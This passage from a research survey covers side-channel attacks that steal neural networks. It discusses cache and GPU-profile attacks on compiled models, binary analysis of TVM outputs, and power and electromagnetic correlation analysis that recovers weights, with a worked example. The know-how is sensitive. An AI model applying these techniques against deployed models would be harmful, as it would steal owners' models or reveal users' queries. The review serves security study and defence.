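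*Obelix* (2025) reports that Intel restricts single-stepping in TDX, its technology for enclaves that protect a whole virtual machine, but that nobody had proposed a countermeasure for the AMD and Arm equivalents, SEV and CCA. Park and colleagues cite successful single-stepping on SEV and, despite Intel's restrictions, on TDX. They expect their method to work wherever an attacker can collect the timings, but they tested it only on SGX.

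### Why compilation defeats the earlier cache attacks

A deep learning compiler turns a trained network into machine code for a particular processor. The open-source compilers TVM and Glow fuse neighbouring layers into single functions, reorder loops and rearrange the weights in memory to make the network run faster. *DeepCache* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Amazon and Meta have used such compilers to run networks on Intel CPUs.

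Liu and colleagues give three reasons why earlier cache attacks fail on the resulting programs:

- **No shared memory.** The program contains its own code for every layer, so there is no common library page for Flush+Reload to watch.
- **No shared mathematical library.** Cache Telepathy relies on finding particular functions in OpenBLAS or MKL beforehand. A compiler writes new code for each network, and the attacker doesn't have that code.
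- **Optimisation.** GANRED, an attack from 2020 that uses only Prime+Probe, builds a copy of the network one layer at a time and compares its cache trace with the victim's. This assumes that a layer behaves the same way in any network. A compiler may fuse or arrange the same layer differently depending on the layers around it.

### Recognising compiled loops

The optimisation that defeats GANRED also creates a new leak. Like OpenBLAS, a compiler divides large calculations into blocks that fit in the cache, but it chooses the blocks separately for each layer. Liu and colleagues give the example of a convolution with 3 × 3 filters, 128 input channels and an output of 14 × 14 × 256 values. The compiler split the output channels into eight groups of 32 and each row of the output into two halves, so the program loops over 8 × 14 × 2 = 224 blocks. A layer of another size would have different loops.

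The inner loops produce a pattern of cache activity that an outside observer can see, and the outer loops determine how often the pattern repeats. The compiler structures these loops according to the network's architecture and the target processor, regardless of the values of the weights. An attacker with the same compiler can therefore record the pattern of any layer in advance.

DeepCache begins with a Prime+Probe trace, a grid with one row per measurement and one column per cache set. Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to turn a piece of this grid into a short list of numbers. The network was trained to produce similar lists for two noisy traces of the same layer and different lists for traces of different layers, which forces it to filter out the noise.

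A second neural network finds where the pattern starts again. It learns to compress and reconstruct the rows of the grid, most of which differ only slightly from the row before. Its reconstruction errors are large where one repetition ends and the next begins, because the rows change abruptly there. The attacker then finds the closest match for the pattern and the number of repetitions in a database of known compiled layers.

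Liu and colleagues collected 30 image classifiers for their tests and kept the two victims, ResNet18 and VGG16, out of the training data. They tried the attack on the L1 cache of the victim's core and on the shared last-level cache.

| Compiler and network | Layer types (L1) | Layer settings (L1) | Layer types (last-level) | Layer settings (last-level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVM, ResNet18 | 95.2% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 92.6% |
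| TVM, VGG16 | 88.2% | 89.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ResNet18 | 94.4% | 71.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, VGG16 | 81.3% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

The last-level cache gave better results, which is surprising because it is slower to measure. Liu and colleagues traced most of the L1 errors to inefficient code from Glow. One inner loop read two new cache lines in each of its 512 passes, enough to fill the 512-line L1 cache twice. Every cache set looked busy whenever the attacker measured, and the trace had no visible pattern. The last-level cache is too large for this loop to fill.

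This accident suggests defending networks by adding code that deliberately accesses the cache sets a layer would otherwise not use. Liu and colleagues proposed this defence but reported no test of it. They also simulated oblivious memory, which hid the patterns but required at least six times as many cache accesses.

As in the earlier cache attacks, the attacker has to infer the connections from the layers' dimensions. This cut the possible arrangements from more than 10 million to 16 for VGG16 and 80 for ResNet18.

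These accuracies come from only two victim networks with just over 20 layers each, so one mistake lowers accuracy by about five percentage points. Both networks consist largely of layer sizes that are common in published networks, so a private design with unusual sizes would be a harder test. The attacker also needs to match the compiler, its settings and probably the processor. Liu and colleagues assumed default optimisation and used one desktop processor.

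### Fused layers on a GPU

Compilation causes a different problem for attacks that use GPU traces. DeepSniffer's decoder can output at most one layer for each kernel. If TVM fuses a convolution, a normalisation and a ReLU into one kernel, the true layer sequence is longer than any sequence the decoder can output.

*Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) trains two models to recover the layers of networks optimised by TVM, which fuses layers. The first model predicts which operations each part of a GPU trace contains. The second turns these operations into a sequence of layers, using the order in which they tend to occur. TVM fuses layers according to rules, so an attacker who trains on enough of its output can learn to undo the fusion. Sun and colleagues report better results than earlier extraction methods on both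 convolutional and recurrent networks.

### Analysing the program file

An owner who installs a compiled network on a customer's device also hands over the program file, and an attacker with the file doesn't need a trace. *LibSteal* (Zhang, Wang and Wu, 2023) showed how much of an architecture an attacker could recover from part of TVM's output. TVM produces a library of layer functions, a description of how the layers connect, and the weights, but the attacker has only the library.

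Each function in this library first checks that its inputs have the expected dimensions, so those dimensions appear in the machine code as plain numbers. LibSteal reads them, lists the layers that could have such dimensions, compiles each candidate with TVM, and compares the resulting code with the victim's. For one function from VGG16, the similarity score was 0.94 for max-pooling, 0.52 for average pooling and 0.27 for a convolution, so LibSteal correctly chose max-pooling. As with DeepCache, the attacker creates the reference material by running the same compiler as the victim.

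Zhang and colleagues connected the recovered layers by matching their dimensions, then trained the resulting networks on the original data.

| Network | Layers recovered | Original accuracy | Accuracy of the retrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 10 of 11 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| VGG16 | 38 of 60 | 93.2% | 90.6% |
| ResNet20 | 49 of 72 | 91.7% | 83.9% |
| MobileNet | 66 of 91 | 83.2% | 75.0% |

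Most of the missing layers were repeats. If a network uses the same layer four times, TVM can compile it once and call it four times, and the library doesn't record the number of calls. A trace complements the program file by recording each call, since the layer leaves its pattern every time it runs.

Newer tools combine the two by running the file. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) monitors a compiled program's memory while it processes an input, and uses the addresses each function accesses to determine how the layers connect and where the weights are. It also turns the machine code back into readable code and has GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, identify what each function calculates.

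Li and colleagues tested NeuroDeX on 96 programs compiled from 12 networks. It identified 99.2% of the functions compiled by TVM and 97.6% of those compiled by Glow. After correcting the remaining errors, they recovered nearly identical copies of the networks from the 88 programs with ordinary weights. For the other eight, which stored their weights as low-precision integers, the copy's top prediction matched the original's 72% of the time on average.

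NeuroDeX also weakens the assumption that the attacker must know the compiler's version. An earlier tool, BTD, trained a separate classifier for each version. Li and colleagues found that more than half of BTD's TVM training examples also appeared in its test data. After they removed the overlap and retrained it, BTD identified only 55% to 80% of TVM's functions on average, depending on the version and level of optimisation. A language model can recognise a convolution from its arithmetic, even if the compiler arranges the code differently. But this requires the program file, so it doesn't help an attacker who has only timings.

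### Compilation as a defence

Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, recommends treating compilation as a security control because TVM's settings can change how much a trace reveals. It adds that compilation doesn't prevent other kinds of extraction. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks on networks that run on users' devices, concludes that layer fusion stops traditional reverse engineering, but that methods based on machine learning recover compiled networks almost perfectly.

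The two views partly concern different attackers. Someone who holds the program file can analyse it directly, and the results from NeuroDeX suggest that compilation offers little protection against this. An attacker on a shared machine can no longer use Flush+Reload and has to build a new database for the victim's compiler and processor. The extra work is modest if the owner uses a public compiler with default settings. With unusual settings, the attacker's database would no longer match the program, but the program would probably run more slowly.

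An owner could also run a compiled network inside an enclave and keep its code encrypted. The attacker would then have neither the program file nor a known library, so LibSteal and NeuroDeX would have nothing to analyse. But the host could still single-step the program and practise on other networks compiled with TVM. Neither Park and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested this combination, so it is unclear whether instruction timings would identify compiled loops as well as they identify the functions of an ordinary library.

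## How well a profile from one system works on another

An attacker needs a copy of the victim's compiler to read a compiled network, and a copy of the right version of the enclave's library to single-step an enclave. But the attacker may have a different chip or an older driver, or may not know which framework the victim uses. Researchers can test whether a reference profile still works in such cases by building it on one system and using it unchanged on another. Four things can differ between the two systems, and published tests cover some more thoroughly than others.

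| What changes | What tests cover |
|---|---|
| the victim's architecture, on the same stack | many networks, mostly built from familiar layers |
| the machine, with the same chip model | little: a test between two cloud providers, which also changed the driver |
| the chip model | mainly two GPUs of the same generation |
| the framework, library or version | PyTorch against TensorFlow, but little on successive versions of one library |

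### A new architecture on the same system

After training on random networks, DeepSniffer and NASPY recovered designs that were not in their training data. Attacks that use much coarser measurements can also work on new networks. *DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices* (Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that used only the figures a system monitor shows to any user. The target was a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer whose CPU and GPU share 4 GB of memory. About every 1.6 milliseconds, the attacker's program recorded the total memory in use, the load on each CPU core and the load on the GPU. Other programs also take up memory, so the researchers rescaled each trace to run from 0 to 1, which made the classifier compare the shapes of the traces instead of the amounts of memory.

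Researchers recorded 400 traces from each of eight families of image-classification networks, such as VGG and ResNet. A classifier trained on these traces identified the right family for 99% of new traces from the same networks. It also identified the right family for 87.2% of traces from networks it had not seen, which belonged to five of the eight families. For example, the training data included ResNet18, 50 and 152, while the test used ResNet34 and ResNet101. Memory use was the most informative measurement, and leaving out GPU load raised the accuracy on unseen networks to 89.8%.

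The "unknown" networks in this test were all related to known ones. The classifier was also sensitive to changes on the same device. When Patwari and colleagues adapted the networks to the smaller images of CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy on known variants fell to 71.7%, and it misclassified every AlexNet trace. A background program that repeatedly encrypted 10 MB of data reduced accuracy to 86.4%, and one that encrypted 50 MB reduced it to 42.6%.

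Extraction attacks have more trouble with a new kind of layer than with a new arrangement of old ones. *PINCH* (Hackett, Trawicki and colleagues, 2022) presents a framework for running published extraction attacks under comparable conditions, and tests DeepSniffer on ten image classifiers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction, DeepSniffer scored between 0.12 and 0.20 on two versions of ConvNeXt, and it failed on RegNet. ConvNeXt replaces ReLU with GELU, a smoother function that is not among DeepSniffer's seven layer types. RegNet's layers are arranged differently from the older block patterns in the random networks used to train DeepSniffer.

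### Rebuilding an attack or reusing a profile

Patwari and colleagues repeated their attack on two more powerful Jetson computers, the Xavier NX and the TX2. They recorded new traces, chose a new trace length and trained a new classifier for each device. With all measurements combined, the classifiers recognised about 99% of the known variants on both devices. For unseen variants, accuracy was 79.8% on the NX and 95.6% on the TX2.

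These results show that memory and processor use reveal a network's family on all three devices. They don't show whether the Nano's classifier would work on the other two, because nobody tested it there. An attacker who repeats the whole preparation gains nothing from the first profile and still needs a copy of the victim's device. Reusing the profile is a harder test because the classifier can succeed only by using features that both systems share.

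Reusing the Nano's classifier on the NX would probably have reduced accuracy. On the NX, the memory traces of DenseNets looked like those of ResNets, while on the Nano the classifier tended to confuse DenseNets with AlexNet or Inception. The NX also ran with two active CPU cores instead of four, so the Nano's classifier would not have received the inputs it was built for. Patwari and colleagues say that the attacker must know the target device and build a new classifier for it.

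Kim and colleagues' time-slice attack worked on three GPU generations, but this is evidence of the same kind because they set it up afresh on each GPU. Hackett and colleagues' results from running DeepRecon on four Intel CPUs are also evidence of this kind. The share of traces assigned to the right family ranged from 32% on an i5-3470 to 84% on an i7-6850K.

That spread weakens Hong and colleagues' argument that DeepRecon's profiles would carry over between machines. A network may make the same function calls on any CPU, but the attacker counts only those that the cache measurement detects. Hackett and colleagues suggest that cache policies and slower responses on older CPUs explain the difference. The counts that varied most between traces were those for ReLU and pooling on the i5-3470, and those for convolutions on the two newest CPUs. A classifier that learned to rely on one set of counts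 would do poorly on a CPU where a different set is informative.

### Another machine with the same chip

Two copies of a chip can run at different speeds because of cooling or power settings, even with identical software. A controlled test of whether a profile from one works on the other would change only the machine. Patwari and colleagues assume that the attacker can buy the same device as the victim, but they trained and tested on the attacker's device.

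In the closest test, Nazaraliyev and colleagues profiled language models on one provider's GH200 and still identified 72% of the traces when they used that profile on another provider's GH200. They describe what carried over as machine-independent structure in how each model loads, such as when the burst of activity begins and how many memory regions are active. But the driver and CUDA versions also differed between the two machines, so the test can't separate the effects of the software from those of the machine.

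### Profiles without the order of events

The most direct tests on different chips and frameworks use a simpler kind of profile. *EZClone* (O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2023) ignores the order in which kernels run and uses only summary figures for each kernel from the profiler nvprof: the number of calls, the total time, and the average, shortest and longest call. These figures vary less between runs than a detailed trace does, and a defence that only shuffles the order of operations would leave many of them unchanged.

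The attacker has to run the profiler on the victim's program. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues assume the attacker has administrator rights, as a customer does when the program runs on their own computer. The later version of the attack, InferNet, also covers shared systems that let ordinary users profile programs.

The 2023 tests covered all 36 image classifiers in the PyTorch library at the start of the work. For each one, the researchers recorded 50 profiles of ten runs on blank input and trained seven standard classifiers on about three quarters of the profiles. The best classifier identified every remaining profile correctly. Three of the 473 available features were enough for this:

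- the total time in a kernel that compares values;
- the average time per call of a batch normalisation kernel;
- the total time in a convolution kernel.

Repeated runs of the same network hardly differ, so a few features are enough to separate 36 networks. With the 25 best features, most of the classifiers needed only one profile per architecture. Collecting a profile takes about 45 seconds, so an attacker with the right system can profile all 36 in under half an hour.

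O'Brien Weiss and colleagues also pruned the networks, setting the least important half of their weights to zero. Classifiers trained on unpruned networks still identified all the pruned ones. This was an easy test, because PyTorch doesn't skip multiplications by zero, so a pruned network runs the same kernels on matrices of the same size. Pruning that removes whole filters would change the size of the matrices, and might well make the networks harder to recognise.

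### From one GPU or framework to another

*InferNet* (Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to 90 architectures and again reported 100% accuracy on a matching system. The total includes ten language models and counts 24 image classifiers twice, once in PyTorch and once in TensorFlow. The transfer tests used only image classifiers.

In one set of tests, the profile came from a Tesla T4, a data-centre GPU, and the victim ran on a Quadro RTX 8000, a workstation GPU, or the other way round. In another set, the profiled system and the victim used different frameworks. The table gives the share of networks identified exactly by the five classifiers that made no mistakes when the GPU and framework matched.

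| Classifier | Matching system | RTX 8000 to T4 | T4 to RTX 8000 | PyTorch to TensorFlow | TensorFlow to PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 100% | 71.4% | 74.6% | 58.2% | 64.1% |
| Random forest | 100% | 42.5% | 45.3% | 51.6% | 41.1% |
| Nearest centroid | 100% | 35.6% | 28.3% | 32.8% | 26.8% |
| K nearest neighbours | 100% | 35.2% | 28.1% | 43.5% | 36.7% |
| Logistic regression | 100% | 34.1% | 28.5% | 26.1% | 20.8% |

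Anwar and colleagues summarise the result across GPUs as 75%, the score of naive Bayes. An attacker would have no obvious reason to choose that classifier, since all five are perfect on the attacker's own machine. An attacker who chose random forest, the best overall on a matching system, would identify fewer than half of the networks on the other GPU. Identifying only a network's family is easier, and naive Bayes was correct about 96% of the time across GPUs.

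Differences in running time are a more likely cause of the errors than missing kernels. In the 2023 version of this test, which gave similar results, all 25 kernels chosen on the RTX 8000 also ran on the T4. In the published examples, the RTX 8000 ran GoogLeNet at an average clock speed of 1,378 MHz and the T4 ran it at 563 MHz. A classifier trained on running times from the faster GPU could mistake a small network on the slower one for a larger network.

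Both GPUs belong to NVIDIA's Turing generation, which should make transfer easier, because a new generation can replace the kernels as well as change their speed. However, the CUDA versions also differed in 2023, so the difference in chips may not account for the whole loss.

Hackett and colleagues tried DeepSniffer on three GPUs from different generations, the GTX 970, GTX 1080 and Tesla V100. Its best scores for any network were 0.71, 0.78 and 0.71, so it kept some of its accuracy on all three. The scores are probably one minus the LER, because some of the other scores are negative. If so, the score of 0.64 for VGG16 in PyTorch corresponds to an LER of 0.36, compared with the 0.020 that Hu and colleagues reported. Hackett and colleagues used a pretrained classifier but don't say which GPU it was trained on, and their versions of PyTorch and CUDA were much newer than those in the original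 study. A different GPU or the newer software could have caused the errors.

Changing the framework reduces accuracy more. Anwar and colleagues found that TensorFlow and PyTorch use largely different kernels for the same networks. Naive Bayes still identified more than half of the TensorFlow networks, and they don't explain how it could with so few kernels in common. DeepSniffer was useless on TensorFlow because the framework launched extra kernels, which the classifier mislabeled as extra layers. Its score for VGG16 was −28.76, which means almost 30 errors for every true layer if the score is one minus the LER.

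When Anwar and colleagues trained on profiles from both frameworks, random forest returned to 100%. The attacker then doesn't need to know which of the two frameworks the victim uses. But both were in the training data, so this doesn't show that the profile would work on a third framework.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tested classifiers on systems left out of their training data. The classifiers used routine GPU monitoring data to detect what kind of work a GPU was doing, a much coarser task than identifying which network it was running. Classifiers trained on eight GPU models could be used on a ninth. Those trained on a single GPU transferred less well, especially from a consumer GPU to a data-centre one. Architecture profiles might also transfer better if attackers built them on several chips, but the InferNet tests involved only two.

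There is less evidence on version changes. Hackett and colleagues ran DeepRecon on TensorFlow 1.10 and 2.10. One of the functions it monitors, which performs matrix multiplication, was no longer usable in 2.10. Accuracy generally fell on three of the four CPUs. The most useful kernels can also change. InferNet's three best features in 2026 all came from two kernels that were not among the top three in 2023, but the GPU and the list of networks also differed between the two studies.

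An attacker can avoid some of these losses by first identifying the victim's engine and GPU, then using a matching profile. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) identified both from a model's replies alone. Making a matching profile with InferNet takes less than an hour, so poor transfer mainly protects victims whose system the attacker can't identify or obtain.

### What the name of a public architecture is worth

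InferNet can identify only architectures on its list. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues don't consider this a serious limit, because the best architectures are public and companies have little reason to develop their own. But if the architecture is public, the result is less valuable to the attacker, who learns only the name of a design that anyone can download.

Knowing a network's architecture family helps an attacker fool it. Patwari and colleagues made adversarial images on several sets of substitute networks and tested them on a DenseNet121 that was trained on CIFAR-10 and classified about 83% of ordinary images correctly. Images made on three DenseNets lowered its accuracy by 55 percentage points. Images made on sets from the wrong family or a mixture of families lowered it by 20 to 32 points.

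The three DenseNet substitutes included DenseNet121, the victim's exact architecture. However, one of the mixed sets also included it and lowered accuracy by only 30 points. For a public network like this one, the attacker could choose good substitutes from the family name alone, without reconstructing any layers.

Knowing the architecture also helps an attacker copy a network from its answers, but it isn't enough to closely copy a network that does a hard task. In an attack called KnockoffNets, the attacker sends images to the victim, records the replies, and trains a network of the same architecture to reproduce them. Hackett and colleagues tested this attack with the correct architecture already known. Their best copies agreed with the victim on 95% of test images of handwritten digits and 52% of those from CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, they agreed on only 29%, even after 80,000 queries.

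The attacker may be able to skip much of that work if the owner started from published weights. Companies often take a public model and train it a little further on their own data. Anwar and colleagues argue that the attacker can then download most of what the network has learned. This works only if the attacker can tell which published weights the owner used, and a kernel profile doesn't show that. InferNet recognised networks after retraining on CIFAR-10 because its best features hardly depend on the weights, so it can't distinguish two models that have the same architecture but were trained differently.

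Identifying a model can also expose its users. Some services send each question to one of several models depending on the question's content. Nazaraliyev and colleagues point out that someone who learns which model handled a question also learns something about the question. This is true even if the models are public, because the secret is what the user asked. How much leaks depends on how the service chooses a model. A separate model for medical questions would reveal more than a split between easy and hard ones.

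The architecture's name is of little use when the provider already advertises it, or when the attacker is a rival looking for new design ideas. If the architecture is private, the classifier returns the wrong name. When an owner has trained a public architecture on private data, nearly all the value is in the weights, which none of these profiles reveals.

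## Recovering weights from power and electromagnetic measurements

Weights are harder to recover than an architecture because they change only the numbers the circuits process, not the order of operations. A circuit draws slightly more power when more of its bits switch between 0 and 1, and its electromagnetic field changes too. An attacker has to measure these tiny differences to recover each of thousands or millions of weights.

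The shared stack still helps an attacker recover weights, because a kernel from a standard library multiplies inputs and weights in a fixed order. An attacker with a copy of the kernel can work out which weight the chip uses at each step. They can also run the kernel on their own device to find the moment in the trace that corresponds to each weight.

### Testing guesses against the trace

The usual method is correlation power analysis (CPA), which cryptographers developed to extract secret keys from devices such as smart cards. It relies on the fact that a chip can't compute a long weighted sum in one step. The chip keeps a running total and adds one product after another:

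z_(i+1) = w_i·x_i + z_i, with z_0 = 0

Here x_i is an input, w_i is the weight that multiplies it, and z_i is the total so far. The attacker knows the inputs and has already found the earlier weights, so they also know z_i. For each possible value of w_i, they calculate the new total and count the bits that differ between it and z_i. They use this count, the Hamming distance, to predict the strength of the signal when the chip overwrites the old total with the new one. They repeat the calculation for many inputs and keep the value of w_i whose predictions correlate best with the measurements.

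Suppose the true weight is 2 and the attacker is comparing 2 with 3. In the first row below, a weight of 2 raises the total from 12 to 22 (01100 to 10110 in binary), which flips three bits.

| Total so far | Input | Bit flips if the weight is 2 | Bit flips if the weight is 3 | Measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 31 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 22 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 19 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 11 |

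The correlation with the signal is 0.99 for a weight of 2 and 0.80 for a weight of 3, so the attacker chooses 2. Real measurements are so noisy that the difference may show only after millions of traces. A real attack also has to compare more candidates, with 256 for an 8-bit integer and about 35,000 for a 16-bit floating-point number between −5 and 5, the range that contains most trained weights.

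Each guess depends on the previous total, so the attacker has to recover the weights in order. They also have to finish each layer before starting the next, because its outputs are the next layer's inputs.

Chips that perform many multiplications at once are harder to attack. In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) simulated noise-free measurements of an array of units that each computed a different neuron. With more than 16 units, the signal from any one of them almost disappeared among the others. An attacker therefore needs a probe that picks up the field from only a small part of a highly parallel chip.

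### From microcontrollers to GPUs

In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) were among the first to apply these methods to neural networks. They attacked fully connected networks on microcontrollers, which perform operations one after another. They recovered the number of layers and neurons, the activation functions and the weights, but not the biases. Their most complex target had four hidden layers of 200 neurons each, according to Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*.

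Coqueret and colleagues also attacked networks on a microcontroller, but without guessing individual weights. Like the enclave attack that used thresholds in the exponential function, their method searches for network inputs at which a neuron crosses a threshold, in this case where the value entering its ReLU changes sign. Electromagnetic measurements reveal whether that value is positive or negative. Where the sign changes, the neuron's weighted sum plus its bias is zero, which gives the attacker one equation. Enough of these equations determine the weights up to a common scaling factor, which the attacker can correct for in the next layer.

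The attacker's copy of a network with 1.7 million weights and biases gave the same answer as the original for 93.2% of inputs. A copy of a shortened version of MobileNet, an image classifier designed for phones, did so for 88.4%. The attacker needs to know the architecture but doesn't need a second device for profiling.

*DeepTheft* (2023) describes an attack that needs no probe because it uses RAPL, a counter that reports the energy use of x86 processors to software. A neural network reconstructs the victim's architecture from the readings, which is a step toward recovering the weights. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes another attack that used RAPL to determine which ReLU neurons were active, and from that recovered all the weights of a network in an SGX enclave. Intel now obscures the readings for such enclaves.

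Until 2023, power and electromagnetic attacks on GPUs had recovered only network architectures. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) extracted the weights of networks running on two small NVIDIA computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. It assumed an attacker who knows the architecture and owns an identical device. The networks ran in TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running trained networks, which selects a ready-made kernel for each layer.

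Horvath and colleagues disassembled these kernels to see how the code adds up the products. On the Nano, the code multiplied two pairs of 16-bit numbers at a time and kept two running totals, which it combined at the end. An attacker who assumed a single total would have predicted the wrong bit flips. To find when the chip used a particular weight, the researchers recorded some traces with that weight fixed and others with it set at random, then looked for the moments when the two sets differed. About 30,000 traces were enough to locate the first weight.

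Recovering the weights' values took far more effort. Horvath and colleagues extracted a filter from each of the first two convolutional layers of EfficientNet, a published image classifier that they had filled with random weights. They needed up to 20 million traces, which took ten days to collect on the Nano and one day on the Orin Nano, where the weights were 8-bit integers. The same traces can be used to recover all the weights, but each 16-bit weight required about six more minutes of computation. At that rate, recovering the 36,864 weights of the example layer would take about five months, although an attacker could divide the work among many GPUs. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

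### Tensor cores

Newer GPUs do most of their matrix arithmetic in tensor cores, which multiply small matrices in a single instruction. *Kraken* extended the attack to these units on the Orin Nano. Performing more multiplications at once should make each weight harder to detect, but in the kernel under attack, each weight multiplied 16 different inputs at the same time. The attack adds up the predicted bit flips for all 16 products, which matches the chip's power use better than a prediction for a single product.

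The attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network with 100,000 to 300,000 traces on average, compared with millions for BarraCUDA. A convolution reuses each weight at different moments as the filter slides across the image. When the attack combined measurements from three of these moments, it needed only about 10,000 traces to recover one weight.

The attacker had to choose the network's inputs, because each total depended on four 8-bit weights, which gives over four billion combinations to test. Setting three of the four inputs to zero leaves one weight to test, with 256 possible values. This doesn't work on a language model, because the model turns text into fixed embedding vectors and the attacker can't set individual numbers in those vectors to zero.

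*Kraken* also includes measurements of an RTX 4090, a desktop GPU, running Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights. The antenna stood a metre away behind glass. In each of three matrices, the attacker already knew seven weights and tried to find the eighth. After two million traces, the correct value ranked first among 5,106 candidates in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. This does not come close to extracting the whole model, but if a company has adapted a public model with LoRA, which trains only a small set of weights, the attacker needs to recover only those.

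### Finding the architecture and the chip's settings

These attacks on weights require the attacker to know the architecture. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered the architecture from Google's Edge TPU, a chip for running networks on small devices. Google doesn't publish the chip's instruction set or explain how its compiler works, so an attacker can't study the code as Horvath and colleagues did.

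Kurian and colleagues instead compared the victim's electromagnetic trace with traces of candidate layers that they ran on the chip themselves. Working one layer at a time, they tried 5,530 combinations of layer type and settings and kept the one whose trace matched best. This took about three hours per layer. They tested 18 published networks with 28 to 242 layers and recovered an average of 99.91% of the settings. One error was in MobileNet V2, where they mistook a fully connected layer with 965 outputs for one with 963.

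Making the comparison traces during the attack avoids the transfer problem, because those traces come from the same chip and software as the victim's trace. The attacker can also identify combinations of layers that no one has profiled. But the attacker must be able to run their own networks on the device, and attacking a 242-layer network would take about a month. Kurian and colleagues also assumed that the attacker would correctly guess which earlier layers feed each Add or Concat layer, and they didn't try to recover the weights.

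Circuits on an FPGA vary from one design to another, so before using CPA, the attacker has to know how many multiplications run at once and how many bits represent each number. Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, recovered both from designs generated by FINN, a public framework. Their attacker shares the FPGA with the victim and builds a power sensor from the FPGA's circuits, so the attack doesn't require physical access.

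They built a profile from 800 traces of each of eight designs, which combined four levels of parallelism with two number formats. A classifier identified the settings with over 95% accuracy, and made no errors when they averaged four traces. All eight designs ran the same five-layer digit classifier, so the test doesn't show how well the profile would work on a different network.

### Why networks are harder to extract than cipher keys

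The attacks on GPUs stopped after one or two layers. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) investigated whether CPA could recover a whole trained network. Three of them had also worked on BarraCUDA.

In a simulation, the attacker had perfect measurements and saw the exact number of bit flips at every step. Under these conditions, correlation power analysis (CPA) recovers the key of AES, a widely used cipher, from fewer than ten traces. Copying a neural network took far more traces, even though the copy only had to be as accurate as the original.

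| Target | Layers | Secret values | Traces needed without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES (first round) | 1 | 16 key bytes | fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | about 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | about 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | about 11 million weights | more than 200,000 |

The number of layers mattered more than the number of weights. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have almost the same number of weights, but ResNet-18 has nearly twice as many layers. In VGG-11, the second layer needed 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000.

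Qaiss and colleagues attribute this to the different purposes of ciphers and networks. A cipher scrambles its data, so different inputs produce very different intermediate values. A classifier discards the differences between images of the same kind, so the values vary less as the layers get deeper. CPA needs this variation to tell candidate weights apart. For instance, if a weight's input is zero in every trace, all candidates give the same prediction.

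A filter applies the same weights at every position in an image, so an attacker can choose to observe it where the inputs vary more. Qaiss and colleagues chose the position where each weight received the most distinct inputs. Without this step, even 40,000 traces weren't enough to recover the weights of VGG-11.

They also found that networks with random weights, like the one in the BarraCUDA tests, are poor stand-ins for trained networks. When they drew weights uniformly from −5 to 5, the numbers soon grew too large for the 16-bit format. With PyTorch's default starting weights, the numbers shrank towards zero. In both cases, CPA got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer onward, but it recovered weights in much deeper layers of the trained network. Photographs similar to the training images also worked better as inputs than random pixels.

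### The rounding problem

Even perfect measurements and 150,000 traces didn't reveal every weight of the small classifier exactly. The main reason is rounding. FP16, the 16-bit floating-point format that many networks use, stores ten bits after the leading digit of each number, so the gaps between the numbers it can represent grow with their size. From 8 to 16, the gap is

2^(3−10) = 0.0078125

The next number the chip can store after 8 is 8.0078125. If the chip adds 0.001 or 0.003 to 8, the result is closer to 8 than to 8.0078125, so it stores 8.

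Suppose the running total is 8 and the next input is 0.1. A weight of 0.01 would add 0.001 and a weight of 0.03 would add 0.003. Both sums round back to 8 and no bits flip, so the attacker can't tell from this trace which weight is right. If the total were 1, the gap between representable numbers would be only about 0.001, and the two weights would produce different totals.

The attacker therefore needs traces in which the running total is small or the input is large. These become rarer towards the end of a long sum, because the total tends to grow as the chip adds more products. Qaiss and colleagues compared each correct weight with the nearest values that FP16 can represent. For the second weight in a filter, the correct weight and a neighbouring value produced the same total for about half of the inputs, rising to nearly all inputs for the last weights in the longest sums.

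An attacker may also recover a filter's weights with all their signs reversed. If none of a layer's inputs are negative, reversing the sign of every weight in a filter changes only the sign bit of each total, so the predicted signals are almost identical. In the small classifier, this error sometimes made the copy misclassify every image of one class. An attacker can detect it with a few labelled images and reverse the signs. In deeper networks, a filter with the wrong signs makes the next layer's predictions fit the trace badly, which reveals the error.

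### Why an approximate copy is easier

A network with many slightly wrong weights can work as well as the original, whereas an AES key with one wrong bit is useless. Part of the reason is again rounding, which can make two different weights produce the same totals on ordinary images. The attacker then can't tell the weights apart, but the network behaves the same with either one. ReLU removes other errors because it turns every negative value into zero, whether or not the value is correct. A weight whose input is always zero can't be recovered, but it also has no effect on the output.

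This is why 5,000 traces were enough for the small classifier. The copy matched the original's accuracy of 84.45%, and adversarial images made using the copy fooled the original about as often as those made using the original.

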